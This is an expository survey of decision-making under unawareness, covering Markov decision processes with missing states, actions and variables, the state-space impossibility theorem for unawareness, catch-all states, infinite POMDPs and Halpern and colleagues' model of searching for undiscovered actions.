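# Decision-making under unawareness: Markov decision processes with unknown states, actions and variables

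## What does it mean for an agent to be unaware of a possibility?

Standard models in decision theory list the states the world might be in, the actions available to the agent and the possible results of each action. The agent may be unsure which state is the real one or how likely each result is, but the list includes everything that can happen. An agent is unaware of a possibility when its model leaves that possibility out, so it cannot assign the possibility a probability.

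When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought imported coal was a workable alternative. Coal's effect on the climate is now one of the best reasons for having chosen hydropower, but it played no part in the decision. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, their philosophical book on such cases, Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Under this definition, an agent can be unaware of a possibility through a lapse of attention or because it lacks a scientific concept, since both leave the possibility out of the decision. In *Awareness*, a survey of the formal literature, Schipper (2014) uses a narrower notion, in which an agent is unaware of a possibility if it has no conception of it, rather than if it merely lacks information about it.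 The difference between these definitions matters less for an artificial agent, because it can take into account only what its model represents.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice using a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P and rewards R. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The reward R(s) is a number that measures how good it is to be in s. The process is "Markov" because the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

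One of the test problems in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) is Coffee-Robot, a small problem in which a robot has to buy coffee at a café and take it to its owner. The robot gets wet if it rains and it has no umbrella. Six binary variables describe the situation: whether the owner has coffee, whether the robot has coffee, whether it is raining, whether the robot is wet, whether it has the umbrella, and which of two places it is in. A state gives a value to each variable, so there are 2⁶ = 64 states. The robot has four actions (move, buy coffee, deliver coffee, get umbrella), which makes 256 state-action pairs. For each pair, the model needs a probability for every possible next state. An episode ends when the owner has coffee.

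A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. Its value in a state s is the total reward the agent can expect from s onwards if it follows the rule, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step the agent waits. Suppose the only reward is 1, for reaching a state in which the user has coffee, and γ is 0.8. The robot is beside the user with the coffee. If delivery works nine times in ten and a failed attempt changes nothing, the value V of this state satisfies V = 0.8 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × V), which gives about 0.78. If the robot is at the café with the coffee, and moving always works, the value is 0.8 × 0.78, or about 0.63.

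To choose well, the agent compares actions. The value of taking a now and following the policy afterwards is

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

and the best policy takes the action with the highest Q in every state. Both formulas presuppose the lists S and A. An action that is not in A never enters the comparison, and a state that is not in S never enters the sum. The true model is the complete MDP that governs what happens, whether or not the agent knows all of it. In the version that Innes and Lascarides study, the robot begins with one variable (whether the user has coffee) and one action (move). Its model has two pairs of state and action where the true model has 256.

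### Risk, unknown probabilities and unawareness

In Coffee-Robot, a robot that knows it rains on three days in ten faces a decision under risk, meaning that the probabilities are given and the robot can calculate the best policy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory, published in the 1940s, applies to this setting. Steele and Stefánsson remark that the probabilities are seldom given in real choices.

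A robot may instead know that it sometimes rains but not how often. The later theories of Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey let the agent supply its own probabilities and revise them in light of evidence. Most of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error, deals with this case. The agent tries actions, counts what follows and replaces its guesses with observed frequencies, but the list of things that might happen stays fixed.

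A robot that is unaware of rain has no variable for it. It may notice that it sometimes comes back wet, but it cannot consider rain as an explanation. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) describes how economists usually distinguish uncertainty from unawareness. An uncertain agent can conceive of an event without knowing whether it occurs, while an unaware agent does not have the event "present to mind".

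Unawareness differs even from the extreme case of the previous condition, in which the agent gives rain a probability of zero. A robot that gives rain a probability of zero gives dry weather a probability of one, so it has an opinion about the weather and would bet heavily on it. The unaware robot has no opinion either way. Schipper describes awareness as symmetric, in the sense that an agent that is aware of a claim is also aware of its denial. For example, anyone who can think that a mould has antibiotic properties can also think that it has none. Knowledge is not symmetric, because an agent that knows a claim does not also know its denial. Unawareness is also hard to test with bets, because offering the robot a bet on rain would make it aware of rain.

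Unawareness also does not show up as an inconsistency in an agent's beliefs. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. She assigns a probability of 0.9 to the moth eating the cactus and 0.1 to its not doing so. These probabilities sum to one, so a consistency check would find nothing wrong, even though she has not considered that the moth might become a pest itself and eat native plants.

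An agent has awareness of unawareness when it knows that its model is probably missing something but doesn't know what. The robot, for example, might reason that it has met surprises before and will meet more. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, point out that an agent has to decide whether to look for missing actions only if it realises that some are missing. It may not know how many there are, so after discovering five actions in some state, it cannot tell whether a sixth exists or whether further search is a waste of time. It may even know what the missing action is worth, just as a mathematician can be sure that a proof of a famous conjecture would be valuable without knowing what the proof is.

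### Missing states, actions and variables

The effect of unawareness depends on which part of the agent's model is incomplete. If a state is missing, the agent cannot plan for it, and a policy it computed beforehand specifies no action there. Someone buying insurance, for example, may overlook a contingency and so never consider whether to cover it. Yet the agent can still reach such a state through ordinary actions and then begin to learn about it. For this reason, Halpern and colleagues consider missing states the lesser problem, provided that the agent knows which actions it can take. Standard learning algorithms can already handle states that the agent discovers as it acts.

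A missing action is harder to discover. The agent cannot deliberately perform an action it has no representation of, and practising the actions it knows will not show it what the unknown one does. A newcomer to a video game may press every arrow key and never suspect that the game also responds to eye movements. A Coffee-Robot that is unaware of the action of getting the umbrella can learn exactly how often it gets wet and still be unable to prevent it. Innes and Lascarides concede that an agent may perform an unknown action by accident, for example by leaning on a button without realising that the button is part of the task. Halpern and colleagues let the agent search deliberately by giving it a special explore action, which may reveal an action it did not know.

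When a state variable is missing, the agent treats different situations as the same. Innes and Lascarides assume that an agent cannot observe a variable it is unaware of, just as a doctor who has never heard of a gene does not test for it. Without the rain variable, Coffee-Robot's 64 states collapse into 32, each covering a rainy case and a dry one. A robot aware only of whether the user has coffee sees two states, each covering 32 of the true states. It can visit every true state many times without being able to tell apart the 32 in each group.

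Steele and Stefánsson illustrate a similar distinction with an everyday choice. A tenant deciding whether to buy a flat has considered that her rent may or may not go up. She then realises that the landlord might sell, which adds a new possibility to the old ones. They call this expansion. Next she hears that interest rates may rise, which divides her existing possibilities into finer ones. They call this refinement. Discovering a missing variable is usually a refinement, but the label can depend on what the agent had taken for granted. The thought that the moth might become a pest is an expansion if the conservationist had tacitly assumed it would do no harm, but a refinement if she had never considered whether it would.

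An agent can have all these gaps at once. In *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides compare a farmer's first model of a harvest with the true one. The first model includes the choice of grain and fertiliser, the rainfall, and the crop's yield and protein content. The true model also includes fungus, weeds, insects, soil type, temperature and bad press, as well as other treatments such as fungicide.

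### Why more data does not close the gap

An agent faces the same choice in every round. Before each round a fair coin toss sets a variable Z to true or false, and the reward depends on Z and on the agent's action:

| | Z true | Z false |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | 1 | 0 |
| Action b | 0 | 1 |

An agent that sees Z takes a when Z is true and b when it is false, and gets a reward of 1 in every round. An agent whose model has no Z sees a single state and two actions that each yield a reward of 1 about half the time. Its average reward is 0.5 whether it always takes a, always takes b or mixes them in any proportion.

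After a hundred trials of action a, the agent's estimate of the average reward will typically be within about 0.05 of the true value, 0.5, and after ten thousand within about 0.005. More data make the agent surer of this value, but both actions average 0.5, so it still has no reason to prefer one. The agent falls short because its policies cannot depend on Z. Without Z, it can average at most 0.5. With Z, it can take the better action in each case and average 1. If Z were true with probability p, the unaware agent could average the larger of p and 1 − p, and would lose the smaller. It therefore loses little by missing a variable that is true 99 per cent of the time, and nothing in this problem by missing one that never changes which action is best.

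The agent's record may not look odd either. Because the coin is tossed afresh each time, the rewards are exactly what the agent would see if both actions gave random rewards and no further variable existed. The agent could find a clue only if it knew something more, for instance that rewards depend on the state alone and involve no chance. Two different rewards in what looks like one state would then prove that something was missing.

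Now suppose that Z keeps its value from one round to the next with probability 0.9. Over the long run, each action, taken every time, still yields 1 in half of the rounds. But if the agent took a in the last round and received 1, then a will yield 1 again with probability 0.9, and if it received 0, with probability 0.1. The visible state is the same in both cases, so the next reward depends on the past as well as on the present state and action. The process that the agent observes therefore no longer has the Markov property, although the true model does. A learning method that relies on this property will average over the two cases and continue to receive 0.5 per round on average. An agent whose policy may depend on its history, as Halpern and colleagues allow, can do better by using the last reward as a rough substitute for the missing variable. If it repeats an action that has just yielded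 1 and switches after one that yielded 0, it receives 0.9 per round on average.

An agent could posit hidden states from the start, as models called partially observable MDPs do. In 2009, Finale Doshi-Velez proposed a version with no limit on the number of hidden states. Innes and Lascarides object that this approach did not address what to do when an agent discovers a new action, and that a hidden state has no stated meaning, which makes it difficult for the agent to explain its decisions or ask an expert a sensible question. Hidden states also don't always improve predictions. In the coin-toss example, a hidden state with two values can recover most of the loss when Z persists but none when every toss is fresh, because knowing that some unseen factor exists does not help the agent predict it. The agent has to find out what the factor is and observe it before acting, and would stay at 0.5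 if it could name the factor but not measure it.

### Where the subject came from

The formal study of awareness began in computer science in 1988, when Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published the first formal model. They wanted to describe reasoners who, unlike the ideal ones of standard logic, do not know every consequence of what they know. Economists took up the subject in the 1990s, beginning with Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini in 1994. By Schipper's account, the economists wanted a narrower notion, in which an agent makes no mistakes about the things it can conceive of but fails to conceive of others. His usual example is the sale of a firm at $100 a share. The owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off the price, the buyer knows of a possible invention that would add $20, and each knows that the other has not thought of it. Whether the two should trade is a question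 about awareness that models of differing information alone do not capture.

Reinforcement learning researchers took up the subject later. Halpern was again involved, co-writing the 2010 paper on MDPs in which the agent does not know all the actions. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) extends the approach to an agent whose set of known states grows as it learns. This work differs in emphasis from the models in logic and game theory, which, as Innes and Lascarides observe, describe unawareness from the standpoint of someone who can see everything, including what the agent lacks. A learning agent has only its own standpoint, and needs a way to discover from there what it is missing.

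## Can a model of possible states represent unawareness?

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, showed that we cannot describe an unaware agent by listing every state and then specifying what the agent fails to take into account. They proved that an agent is unaware of nothing if it meets three modest conditions on unawareness and also knows every tautology. A tautology is a statement that is true in all states, such as "it is raining or it is not".

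### Knowledge in a state space

Let Ω be the set of all states. An event is a set of states, so the event of rain contains every state in which it rains. For each state ω, let P(ω) be the set of states that the agent considers possible when ω is the true one. The agent knows an event E in ω if E contains all of these states. The event that the agent knows E is therefore

K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}

The symbol ¬E stands for all the states outside E, and ∅ for the empty event, which never happens.

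Dekel and colleagues take their main example from Sherlock Holmes. In state a, a man has broken into the house and the dog barks. In state b, a strange dog has got in and the cat howls. In state c, there is no intruder and both animals are quiet. Watson understands the noises but draws no conclusion from silence, so the states he considers possible are P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}. In c, he does not know that a man has broken in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he lacks this knowledge only in b and c, and in c he considers a possible too.

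Several economists had taken not knowing something, and not knowing that one doesn't know it, as a sign of unawareness. For example, a man having a house built might never consider that city regulations could forbid his driveway. He doesn't know that they forbid it, and it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know.

The Watson model nevertheless gives the wrong result about whether Watson is aware of his own unawareness. Suppose Watson counts as unaware of an event when he does not know it, does not know that he does not know it, and so on without end. Then he is unaware of {a} only in state c, so the event "Watson is unaware of {a}" is {c}. Watson does not know {c} in any state. Since he knows whatever is true in every state, he always knows that he does not know {c}, so he counts as aware of {c}. Even in state c, where he is unaware of {a}, he is therefore aware of the event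 "Watson is unaware of {a}".

### The theorem and its proof

Let U(E) be the event that the agent is unaware of E. Dekel and colleagues require only that U meet three conditions for every event E, and they do not say how to calculate it.

The plausibility condition is U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)), which means that an agent unaware of E does not know E and does not know that it does not know E.

KU introspection requires that K(U(E)) = ∅, meaning that the agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event E. It may know that it is unaware of something, without knowing what.

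AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

The assumption about tautologies has the name necessitation and reads K(Ω) = Ω, since a tautology is true in every state. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, sets out the proof in one chain, which has four steps:

1. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), by AU introspection.
2. U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))), by plausibility, with the event U(E) in the place of E.
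3. ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω), because KU introspection makes K(U(E)) empty, so that its complement is Ω.
4. ¬K(Ω) = ∅, by necessitation.

So U(E) is empty for every E. Suppose Coffee-Robot is unaware of rain. By the first two steps, it does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of rain. But "the robot does not know that it is unaware of rain" is true in every state, so it is equivalent to a tautology. The robot knows every tautology, so it must know this too, which is a contradiction.

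Giving up necessitation alone does not help much. The first three steps still show that an agent that is unaware of anything does not know Ω. Most models of knowledge also assume monotonicity, meaning that an agent that knows E also knows every event that E implies. Every event implies Ω, so an agent that does not know Ω knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues found a three-state example that violates both assumptions, meets all three conditions and contains some genuine unawareness. In one of its states, however, the agent is aware of Ω but does not know it. They consider this unreasonable, because anyone who is aware of rain should at least know that it is either raining or not. Once they require an agent that is aware of any event to know Ω, an agent that is unaware of one event is unaware of every event.

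### Which assumption to give up

Since the proof is valid, anyone who wants to model unawareness has to reject one of its assumptions. Two of these are easy to miss, and Dekel and colleagues call them real states and event sufficiency. The first is that every statement is either true or false in every state. The second is that whether the agent knows a statement, or is aware of it, depends only on the set of states in which the statement is true. "It is raining or it is not" and "the owner has coffee or does not" are both true in every state in Ω, so under event sufficiency a robot that knows the trivial truth about coffee also knows the one about rain.

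Some responses change one of the conditions used in the proof. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps a single state space and revises necessitation. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* uses states that describe only part of the world, so a statement may be neither true nor false in them. It also disputes the second half of plausibility, that an unaware agent does not know that it does not know. Dekel and colleagues had defended plausibility with the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know. But Dekel and colleagues use "unaware" to mean that she did not foresee such a disease, and in that sense plausibility is hard to deny.

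Fritz and Lederman (2016) argue in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* that the three conditions should apply only to the states that the modeller wants to describe. Other states are in the model only to represent what an agent thinks. For example, a model of a coin that landed heads also needs a tails state, to represent the doubt of someone who has not seen the coin. Fritz and Lederman give a three-state model. In one of the states it is meant to describe, all three conditions hold and the agent knows every tautology but is still unaware of something. The agent considers possible another state, where KU introspection fails, but that state does not describe a real situation.

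Fritz and Lederman then prove a new impossibility result that avoids this weakness. Suppose an agent that is aware of a denial is aware of what it denies, and an agent that is aware of "E and F" is aware of both parts. E is the same event as "E and Ω", so an agent that is aware of any E is aware of Ω, and therefore of ∅, which Ω denies. But ∅ is the same event as "∅ and F" for any F, so the agent is aware of every F too. Fritz and Lederman avoid this conclusion by distinguishing three senses of awareness (attending to something, having the concepts for it, and being able to process it) and denying that the rule about "and" holds for all three. The rule is difficult to deny for an agent whose states are built from variables, because Coffee-Robot, for example, cannot represent "it is raining and the robot is wet" without a variable for each part. A single state space with event sufficiency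 therefore still cannot represent unawareness that comes from a missing variable.

### Restricting sentences or separating the spaces

Of the two best-known responses, the first gives up event sufficiency and the second gives up real states. The sale of the firm from the previous section shows how they work. The owner has thought of a possible lawsuit but not of a possible invention, and the buyer has thought of the invention but not of the lawsuit. Each event may or may not happen, so there are four states, and neither party has information that rules any of them out.

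In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), which presents an early version of their 1988 model, Fagin and Halpern require an agent to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Their model keeps all four states and adds a list of sentences for each agent. The owner's list contains every sentence built from "the lawsuit happens", and the buyer's list contains every sentence built from "the invention happens". An agent implicitly knows a sentence that is true in all the states it considers possible, and explicitly knows it if the sentence is also on its list. The owner implicitly knows both "the lawsuit happens or it does not" and "the invention happens or it does not", but he explicitly knows only the one about the lawsuit. He can therefore explicitly know one sentence but not another that is true in exactly the same states, so event sufficiency fails for explicit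 knowledge, as does necessitation. Logicians are still extending this approach. For example, *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) embeds Fagin and Halpern's logic in a more expressive one.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, use several state spaces and order them by how much each can express. The firm needs four:

| What the space can express | Number of states | Whose view it represents |
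|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit and invention | 4 | The analyst's |
| Lawsuit only | 2 | The owner's |
| Invention only | 2 | The buyer's |
| Neither | 1 | The view each party attributes to the other |

Each state in a richer space has a counterpart in every poorer one. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) describes this mapping as erasing the facts that the poorer space cannot express. Whichever of the four full states is true, the states the owner considers possible are the two in the lawsuit space. The claim about the invention is neither true nor false in these states, so the real-states assumption fails. *A representation theorem for events within lattice structures of state-spaces* (2025) points out that treating an event as just a set of states ignores the ordering of the spaces, so a description of an event has to include the space that can express it.

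This blocks the proof at its third step. The complement of an event about the invention now includes only states in spaces that can express the invention. "The invention happens or it does not" is true in every state of those spaces, but the states that the owner considers possible are in other spaces. He therefore does not know this tautology, and the proof shows only that an agent unaware of the invention is unaware of it.

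The two models also differ in who could use them. Schipper observes that Fagin and Halpern's model suits an outside observer, because anyone who showed it to the buyer would make him aware of the lawsuit. It also contains implicit knowledge that the agent cannot use. For example, Newton might implicitly know the theory of relativity, but it could not have guided anything he did. The ordered spaces include a smaller model for each party. The owner's consists of the lawsuit space and the one-state space below it, and he could reason with it without learning of the invention.

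The two approaches are closer than they look, however. *Awareness Logic* (2020) starts from a single ordinary model and makes a restricted copy of it for each choice of basic statements, which recreates the ordered spaces. *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (2023) arranges Fagin and Halpern's models in a similar order. A modeller can therefore start from the outside description and derive from it what the agent can use.

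Work on unaware learning agents uses a similar approach. Innes and Lascarides keep one list of variables for the true problem and another for those the agent knows at time t. If Coffee-Robot is unaware of the rain variable, it can still use ordinary probabilities over its 32 states. The 1998 theorem is no obstacle, because those states aren't used to describe what the robot is unaware of.

But with these 32 states, the robot also cannot suspect that something is missing. KU introspection would allow this suspicion, as long as the robot did not identify what was missing. To express the suspicion in a formal language, the robot would need a sentence such as "there is some fact of which I am unaware". Fritz and Lederman report that sentences that generalise over facts in this way have caused major difficulties for existing theories of awareness, though not for their own.

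### A catch-all state

A simpler way to allow for the unknown is to add one more state, a catch-all for everything the agent has not thought of. Philosophers have long debated the same device in the theory of belief. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, gives the example of someone who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. The catch-all is the possibility that the book is neither. Learning about short stories then only divides this existing possibility into finer ones.

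In an MDP, a catch-all needs two numbers. Suppose that action a leads to it with probability ε, that being there is worth c, and that V̄ is the average value of the next state if the agent stays within its known model. Then

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ[(1 − ε)V̄ + εc]

Suppose V̄ is 0.7 for action a and 0.6 for action b, and that a leads to the catch-all one time in ten while b never does. Action a is better if 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1c > 0.6, that is, if c > −0.3. The decision therefore depends on c, the value of a state the agent knows nothing about.

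The probability ε is hard to justify. The statisticians Dennis Lindley and George Barnard disagreed about it in a discussion published in 1962, part of which *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces. Lindley was content to reserve any probability ε below one for hypotheses nobody had listed. Barnard replied that the probabilities of the listed hypotheses would then depend on ε, which could be anything up to one. De Canson quotes several philosophers who consider the problem insoluble, including Wesley Salmon, who wrote of the "utter intractability" of this probability, but she argues that the difficulty is no reason to reject catch-alls. An agent also has some evidence about ε, since it can count how often it has met new states.

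The agent can learn much less about c from its record of surprises. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.8, the value of any state lies between 0 and 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, which at least limits c. If the agent cannot rule out a much larger loss, c could be almost any negative number. Experience does not determine c either, because once the agent visits a new state, it can represent that state separately in the model. The catch-all then covers only the states still unvisited, which may be nothing like the one just found. Steele and Stefánsson argue that an agent can still reasonably anticipate discoveries, and choice theory offers several ways to do so.

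A modeller might avoid the problem by using the same ε and c for every action. In a single choice, this doesn't change which action is best, because it multiplies every action's value by the same factor and adds the same amount to each. In a problem that never ends, where the agent never returns from the catch-all, it has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ε). With γ at 0.8 and ε at 0.05, the new factor is 0.76. The agent becomes slightly more impatient but no more careful about unfamiliar actions. A catch-all can make the agent cautious only if the agent knows which actions are more likely to lead to it.

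Even with good numbers, a catch-all state covers only one kind of gap. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) distinguishes two ways one agent's language can be less aware than another's. It may draw coarser distinctions, or it may have the same vocabulary but allow for fewer possibilities. A catch-all state makes room for possibilities outside the model but does not divide the states inside it. In the coin-toss problem of the previous section, the agent that lacks the variable Z is in its one known state in every round, so it never enters the catch-all and still earns 0.5 instead of 1. A catch-all action would be no better by itself, because the agent cannot carry out the instruction "do something I have not thought of".

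### Infinitely many hidden states

Doshi-Velez's *The Infinite Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (2009) put a catch-all into a working learning system. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent does not see the state. It receives observations that depend on the state and keeps a probability for each state it might be in. Most methods for learning a POMDP require the number of hidden states in advance, but Doshi-Velez's does not.

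The agent starts with a rule that gives some probability to every state in an endless list. The rule works like breaking up a stick of length one. The first state gets a random share of the stick, the second gets a random share of the remainder, and so on. In one setting, the pieces average 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The lengths add up to one over the whole list, but some of the stick always remains for states further down. For each state and action, the rule then draws probabilities for the next state that vary around the lengths of the pieces.

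In a finite time the agent can visit only finitely many states, so it models these individually and lets one catch-all represent the rest. The catch-all has a definite probability. Suppose the agent has two states in its model, with initial shares of 1/2 and 1/4, which leaves 1/4 for the catch-all, and the initial rule counts as much as one observation. After nine recorded moves from a given state under a given action, all to known states, the chance that the next one leads somewhere new is 0.25/(1 + 9), or 2.5 per cent. The catch-all's value also comes from the initial rule, since the agent expects unvisited states to behave like the average state under that rule. Both the probability and the value therefore depend on settings that the designer chose. The agent's estimates for states it visits often soon improve with experience, but it learns little about unvisited states.

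Doshi-Velez tested how the system responds to surprise in a game with three doors. One door hides a reward of 10 and the other two hide tigers, which carry a penalty of 100. The agent can listen before it opens a door, and hears the right answer 85 per cent of the time. For the first 100 episodes, she never put the reward behind the third door, and the agent learned never to open it. When she then allowed the reward behind any door, the agent's average reward dipped and soon recovered. On five standard problems, the system usually inferred fewer hidden states than the true model has, and this often did little harm. In a grid world with 26 states, it inferred about 7 on average and scored −13, while an agent that used a similar method and knew the true number scored −51. In a network problem, it scored 6,508, somewhat worse than that agent's 7,267.

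These surprises all involved actions, possible observations and possible reward values that the designer had given the system at the start. In the door game, the third door was always among the agent's actions. Such an agent can discover that the world has more states than it had inferred, but it cannot represent a loss bigger than any the designer listed.

An expert can tell an agent which action is best without naming the state, which partly answers Innes and Lascarides' objection that hidden states have no stated meaning. Doshi-Velez mentions an earlier system that learns in this way, from questions about policies. Innes and Lascarides' own expert gives similar advice when it tells the agent that a different action would have been better in the last step, and it deliberately leaves the description of the state vague. But the infinite model cannot incorporate advice about what to look at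 if this requires a new observation, because its list of observations is fixed. If the expert says that it was raining, for example, the model has no observation for rain.

Their other objection, that the model has no procedure for a newly discovered action, looks easier to address. The initial rule draws the effects of each action separately in each state, so a designer could likewise draw effects for the new action and keep everything the agent has learned about the old ones. Doshi-Velez did not work this out, but nothing in her construction seems to prevent it. However, this repair applies only once the agent has the new action. The infinite model reserves probability for unvisited states but not for undiscovered actions, so it gives the agent no reason to search for new actions.

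## When can an agent learn to act well if it does not know all its actions?

An agent that suspects it is missing an action needs a way to search for it and some idea of how likely the search is to succeed. Halpern and colleagues add both to an ordinary MDP and prove that the chance of success on each search determines whether the agent can learn to act nearly optimally, and roughly how long that takes.

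### The parts of the model

An MDP with unawareness, or MDPU, starts from a true model (S, A, P, R) in which the reward depends on the current state, the action and the next state. S₀ is the set of states the agent is aware of at the start. For each state s, g_A(s) is the set of possible actions and g₀(s) is the subset the agent knows. The agent can therefore be aware of an action in one state but not in another. For example, Coffee-Robot might know that it can get an umbrella at its owner's home but not that it can also get one at the café.

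The set A contains only useful actions, which in the video game mentioned earlier are the few inputs that have any effect. Halpern and colleagues leave the larger space of potential actions out of the formal model, because a player who thinks only of arrow keys does not see herself as searching a larger space. They replace it with the explore action a₀, which is available in every state. Taking a₀ leaves the agent in the same state, whether or not it reveals a new action.

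The discovery probability D(j,t) is the agent's own estimate of the chance that the t-th consecutive search in a state reveals a new action, given that j actions remain undiscovered there and the first t − 1 searches failed. The agent need not know j, since it can estimate how likely a search would be to succeed if one action were missing, or two, and so on. The model also has two rewards for searching, R⁺(s) for a search that succeeds and R⁻(s) for one that fails, with R⁻(s) no larger than R⁺(s). In chess, for example, where exploring means thinking, a failed search wastes time on the clock and finding a good move can be a thrill.

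Halpern and colleagues assume that D(j,t) never falls as j rises, so a search is at least as likely to succeed when more actions are missing. How D changes with t depends on the kind of search. Suppose someone looks for the power button on a new phone by checking 100 spots once each. The first check succeeds with probability 1/100. After 50 failures, only 50 spots remain, so the next check succeeds with probability 1/50. If the first 99 fail, the hundredth is certain to succeed. If she instead presses a random spot each time and forgets where she has pressed, the probability stays at 1/100.

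For a mathematician looking for a proof, D falls with t. Halpern and colleagues explain that she becomes discouraged and increasingly suspects that no proof exists. But D(1,t) already assumes that there is something to find, so the fall is easier to understand as growing doubt about her methods. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her methods can reach the proof, and that if they can, each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. Her first attempt then has a 5 per cent chance of success. After ten failures, the chance that her methods can reach the proof has dropped to about 26 per cent, and her next attempt has only a 2.6 per cent chance of success.

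### When searching may never succeed

Halpern and colleagues judge an agent by its undiscounted average reward per step over a long run. An agent can learn to act near-optimally if, for any margin ε and any failure probability δ, there is a time after which its average reward stays within ε of the best achievable, with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold in every MDP compatible with what the agent knows at the start.

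Consider an agent in a problem with a single state. It knows one action, which pays r₁ at each step. It also knows that exactly one other action exists and that this action pays r₂, which is more than r₁. All it lacks is the action itself. Let D(1,t) = 1/(t + 1)², so that the first search succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9 and the third with probability 1/16. The chance that the first t searches all fail is

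(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

Each factor 1 − 1/n² equals (n − 1)/n × (n + 1)/n, so the product becomes (1/2 × 3/2)(2/3 × 4/3)(3/4 × 5/4) and so on, and everything cancels except the first and last fractions. The chance that the agent has found nothing is 0.75 after one search, about 0.545 after ten and about 0.505 after a hundred, and it never falls to 1/2. However long the agent searches, it is more likely than not to miss the better action, so its expected average reward stays below (r₁ + r₂)/2. If the known action gives a reward of 0.2 and the missing one gives 1, no method of learning can raise the expected average to 0.6.

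The same thing happens whenever every D(1,t) is below 1 and the sum D(1,1) + D(1,2) + … is finite. The terms of a finite sum shrink towards zero, so some number c below 1 is at least as large as all of them. (If every term is zero, no search ever succeeds, so take c to be positive.) For any x between 0 and c,

1 − x ≥ (1 − c)^(x/c)

because the curve ln(1 − x) bends downwards and so lies above the straight line joining its values at 0 and c. Putting each D(1,t) in the place of x and multiplying the results shows that the chance of failing for ever is at least

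d = (1 − c)^(Σ/c)

where Σ is the whole infinite sum. Since Σ is finite, d is greater than zero. In the example, c is 1/4 and Σ is about 0.645, which gives a d of about 0.476, slightly below the exact value of 1/2.

The condition that every D(1,t) be below 1 is necessary. In the search for the phone's button, the hundred probabilities add up to only about 5.2, but the last is 1, so the search is certain to succeed.

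Missing an action can reduce the agent's reward. The agent must do well in every MDP compatible with its knowledge, so Halpern and colleagues can choose an unfavourable one. In this MDP, a certain state has exactly one undiscovered action, which gives the maximum reward and keeps the agent in that state. All other undiscovered actions belong to other states and lead to this one. Let r₂ be the best average reward with the action and r₁ the best without it. Since the agent misses the action with probability at least d, its expected average reward is at most (1 − d)r₂ + dr₁, which is d(r₂ − r₁) less than r₂.

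This construction explains why the theorem uses D(1,t) even when the agent knows that many actions are missing. If there are two or more states, all but one of the missing actions might be in other states. In a problem with only one state, all j missing actions must be in that state, so the sum of D(j,t) has to be finite instead. The theorem also requires that at least one action be missing and that the maximum reward exceed what the agent can earn with the actions it knows, since otherwise it would gain nothing by searching.

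The impossibility result holds even if the agent knows every state, the total number of actions, the maximum reward, and the effects and rewards of all the actions it is aware of. Halpern and colleagues conclude that if a robot has too little chance of discovering the actions it needs, engineers should program those actions by hand.

When every D(1,t) is below 1, a finite sum is equivalent to a positive probability that the search will never succeed. The mathematician who doubts her methods is in this position because she thinks there is an even chance that they can't reach the proof. But the theorem also applies to someone who puts that chance at one in a million, and her expected loss from this source is only a millionth of the difference between r₂ and r₁. An agent that cannot learn to act near-optimally in the formal sense may therefore lose half of what it could have gained, or almost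 nothing, depending on d.

### Learning what the known actions do

After an agent finds an action, it still has to learn what the action does. Halpern and colleagues adapt the RMAX algorithm for this. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) designed RMAX for two-player games in *R-max*. An MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one move, and *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (2011) sets out the simpler version of the algorithm for MDPs.

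An agent using RMAX plans with a model that is deliberately too optimistic. The model contains the real states and one fictitious state, where every action earns the maximum reward R_max forever. At first, every action in every state leads to the fictitious state. The agent computes the best policy for this model and follows it for T steps, recording where each action leads and what it earns. Once the agent has tried an action K₁ times in a state, it counts that state-action pair as known, replaces the pair's fictitious entry with the observed rewards and transition frequencies, and computes a new policy.

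For example, suppose R_max is 1, and an agent in a single state knows that one action gives a reward of 0.7. It has never tried a second action, so its model assumes that action gives a reward of 1, and the agent tries it. If the second action actually gives 0.4, the agent goes back to the first after K₁ tries. It needs no separate rule about when to experiment, because its model assumes the maximum reward for any action the agent has not yet tried enough times.

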